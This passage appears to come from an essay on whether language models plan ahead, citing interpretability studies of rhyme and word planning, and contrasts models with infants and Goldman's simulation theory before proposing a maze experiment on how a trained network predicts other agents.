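Later work suggests that such planning depends on the model and the task. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found that Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model, wrote the same kind of couplet without choosing the last word in advance. On similar coding problems, it sometimes planned and sometimes did not. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) compared Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters and found that larger models were better at planning. For instance, they represented the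 word "accountant" before they wrote it, which led them to write "an" instead of "a". But in couplets even the large models seldom planned far ahead, although they often represented a rhyme in advance.

Planning a word ahead is also not enough to make the model a learned optimizer. The model holds a target word and writes toward it, but the experiments do not show it searching through many plans for the one that best meets an objective. The target does not last beyond the line, and it comes from the rhyme a poet would need at that point rather than from a goal of the model's own. The result is therefore consistent with planning on the poet's behalf. The experiments did not address whether the model finds the rhyme as a poet does.

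### Why findings about people do not carry over

Experiments on people cannot predict what researchers will find in networks, because the two differ too much and learn from different data. A three-month-old has watched a few people for a few months and has moved her own body. A language model has been trained on far more accounts of human action than anyone could read, including many that state the goal and explain the plan. Even if infants expect efficient action before they can reach, that would not show whether a network needs experience of acting. If a network learns from millions of examples to expect efficient action, infants may still be unable to learn this from the few they have seen.

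People predict others to do something, such as catch a ball, and can ignore details that don't matter for it. A network trained only on prediction is penalized for every detail it gets wrong, including people's spelling mistakes, so it may learn far more about how particular people err than an observer would need.

The difference in architecture matters most for Goldman's theory. A person can use her own decision-making to predict others because she would have it even if she never predicted anyone. A network that has only learned to predict has no decision-making of its own to reuse, and if it plans, it learned to do so in order to predict the people in its data. For the same reason, the activity in a person's motor system when she watches someone reach has no clear counterpart in such a network.

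This changes once developers train the network to act, because it then makes choices of its own. Researchers could use the idea behind the coffee mugs to test whether the network predicts others from those choices. They could train it to avoid red squares in a maze, though this has nothing to do with its goal, and then ask it to predict the path of an agent that has shown no sign of avoiding them. If it expected the agent to go around the red squares too, it would probably be using its own decision-making. If it predicted the shortest path, it would be planning for the agent, or have learned that most agents take that path.
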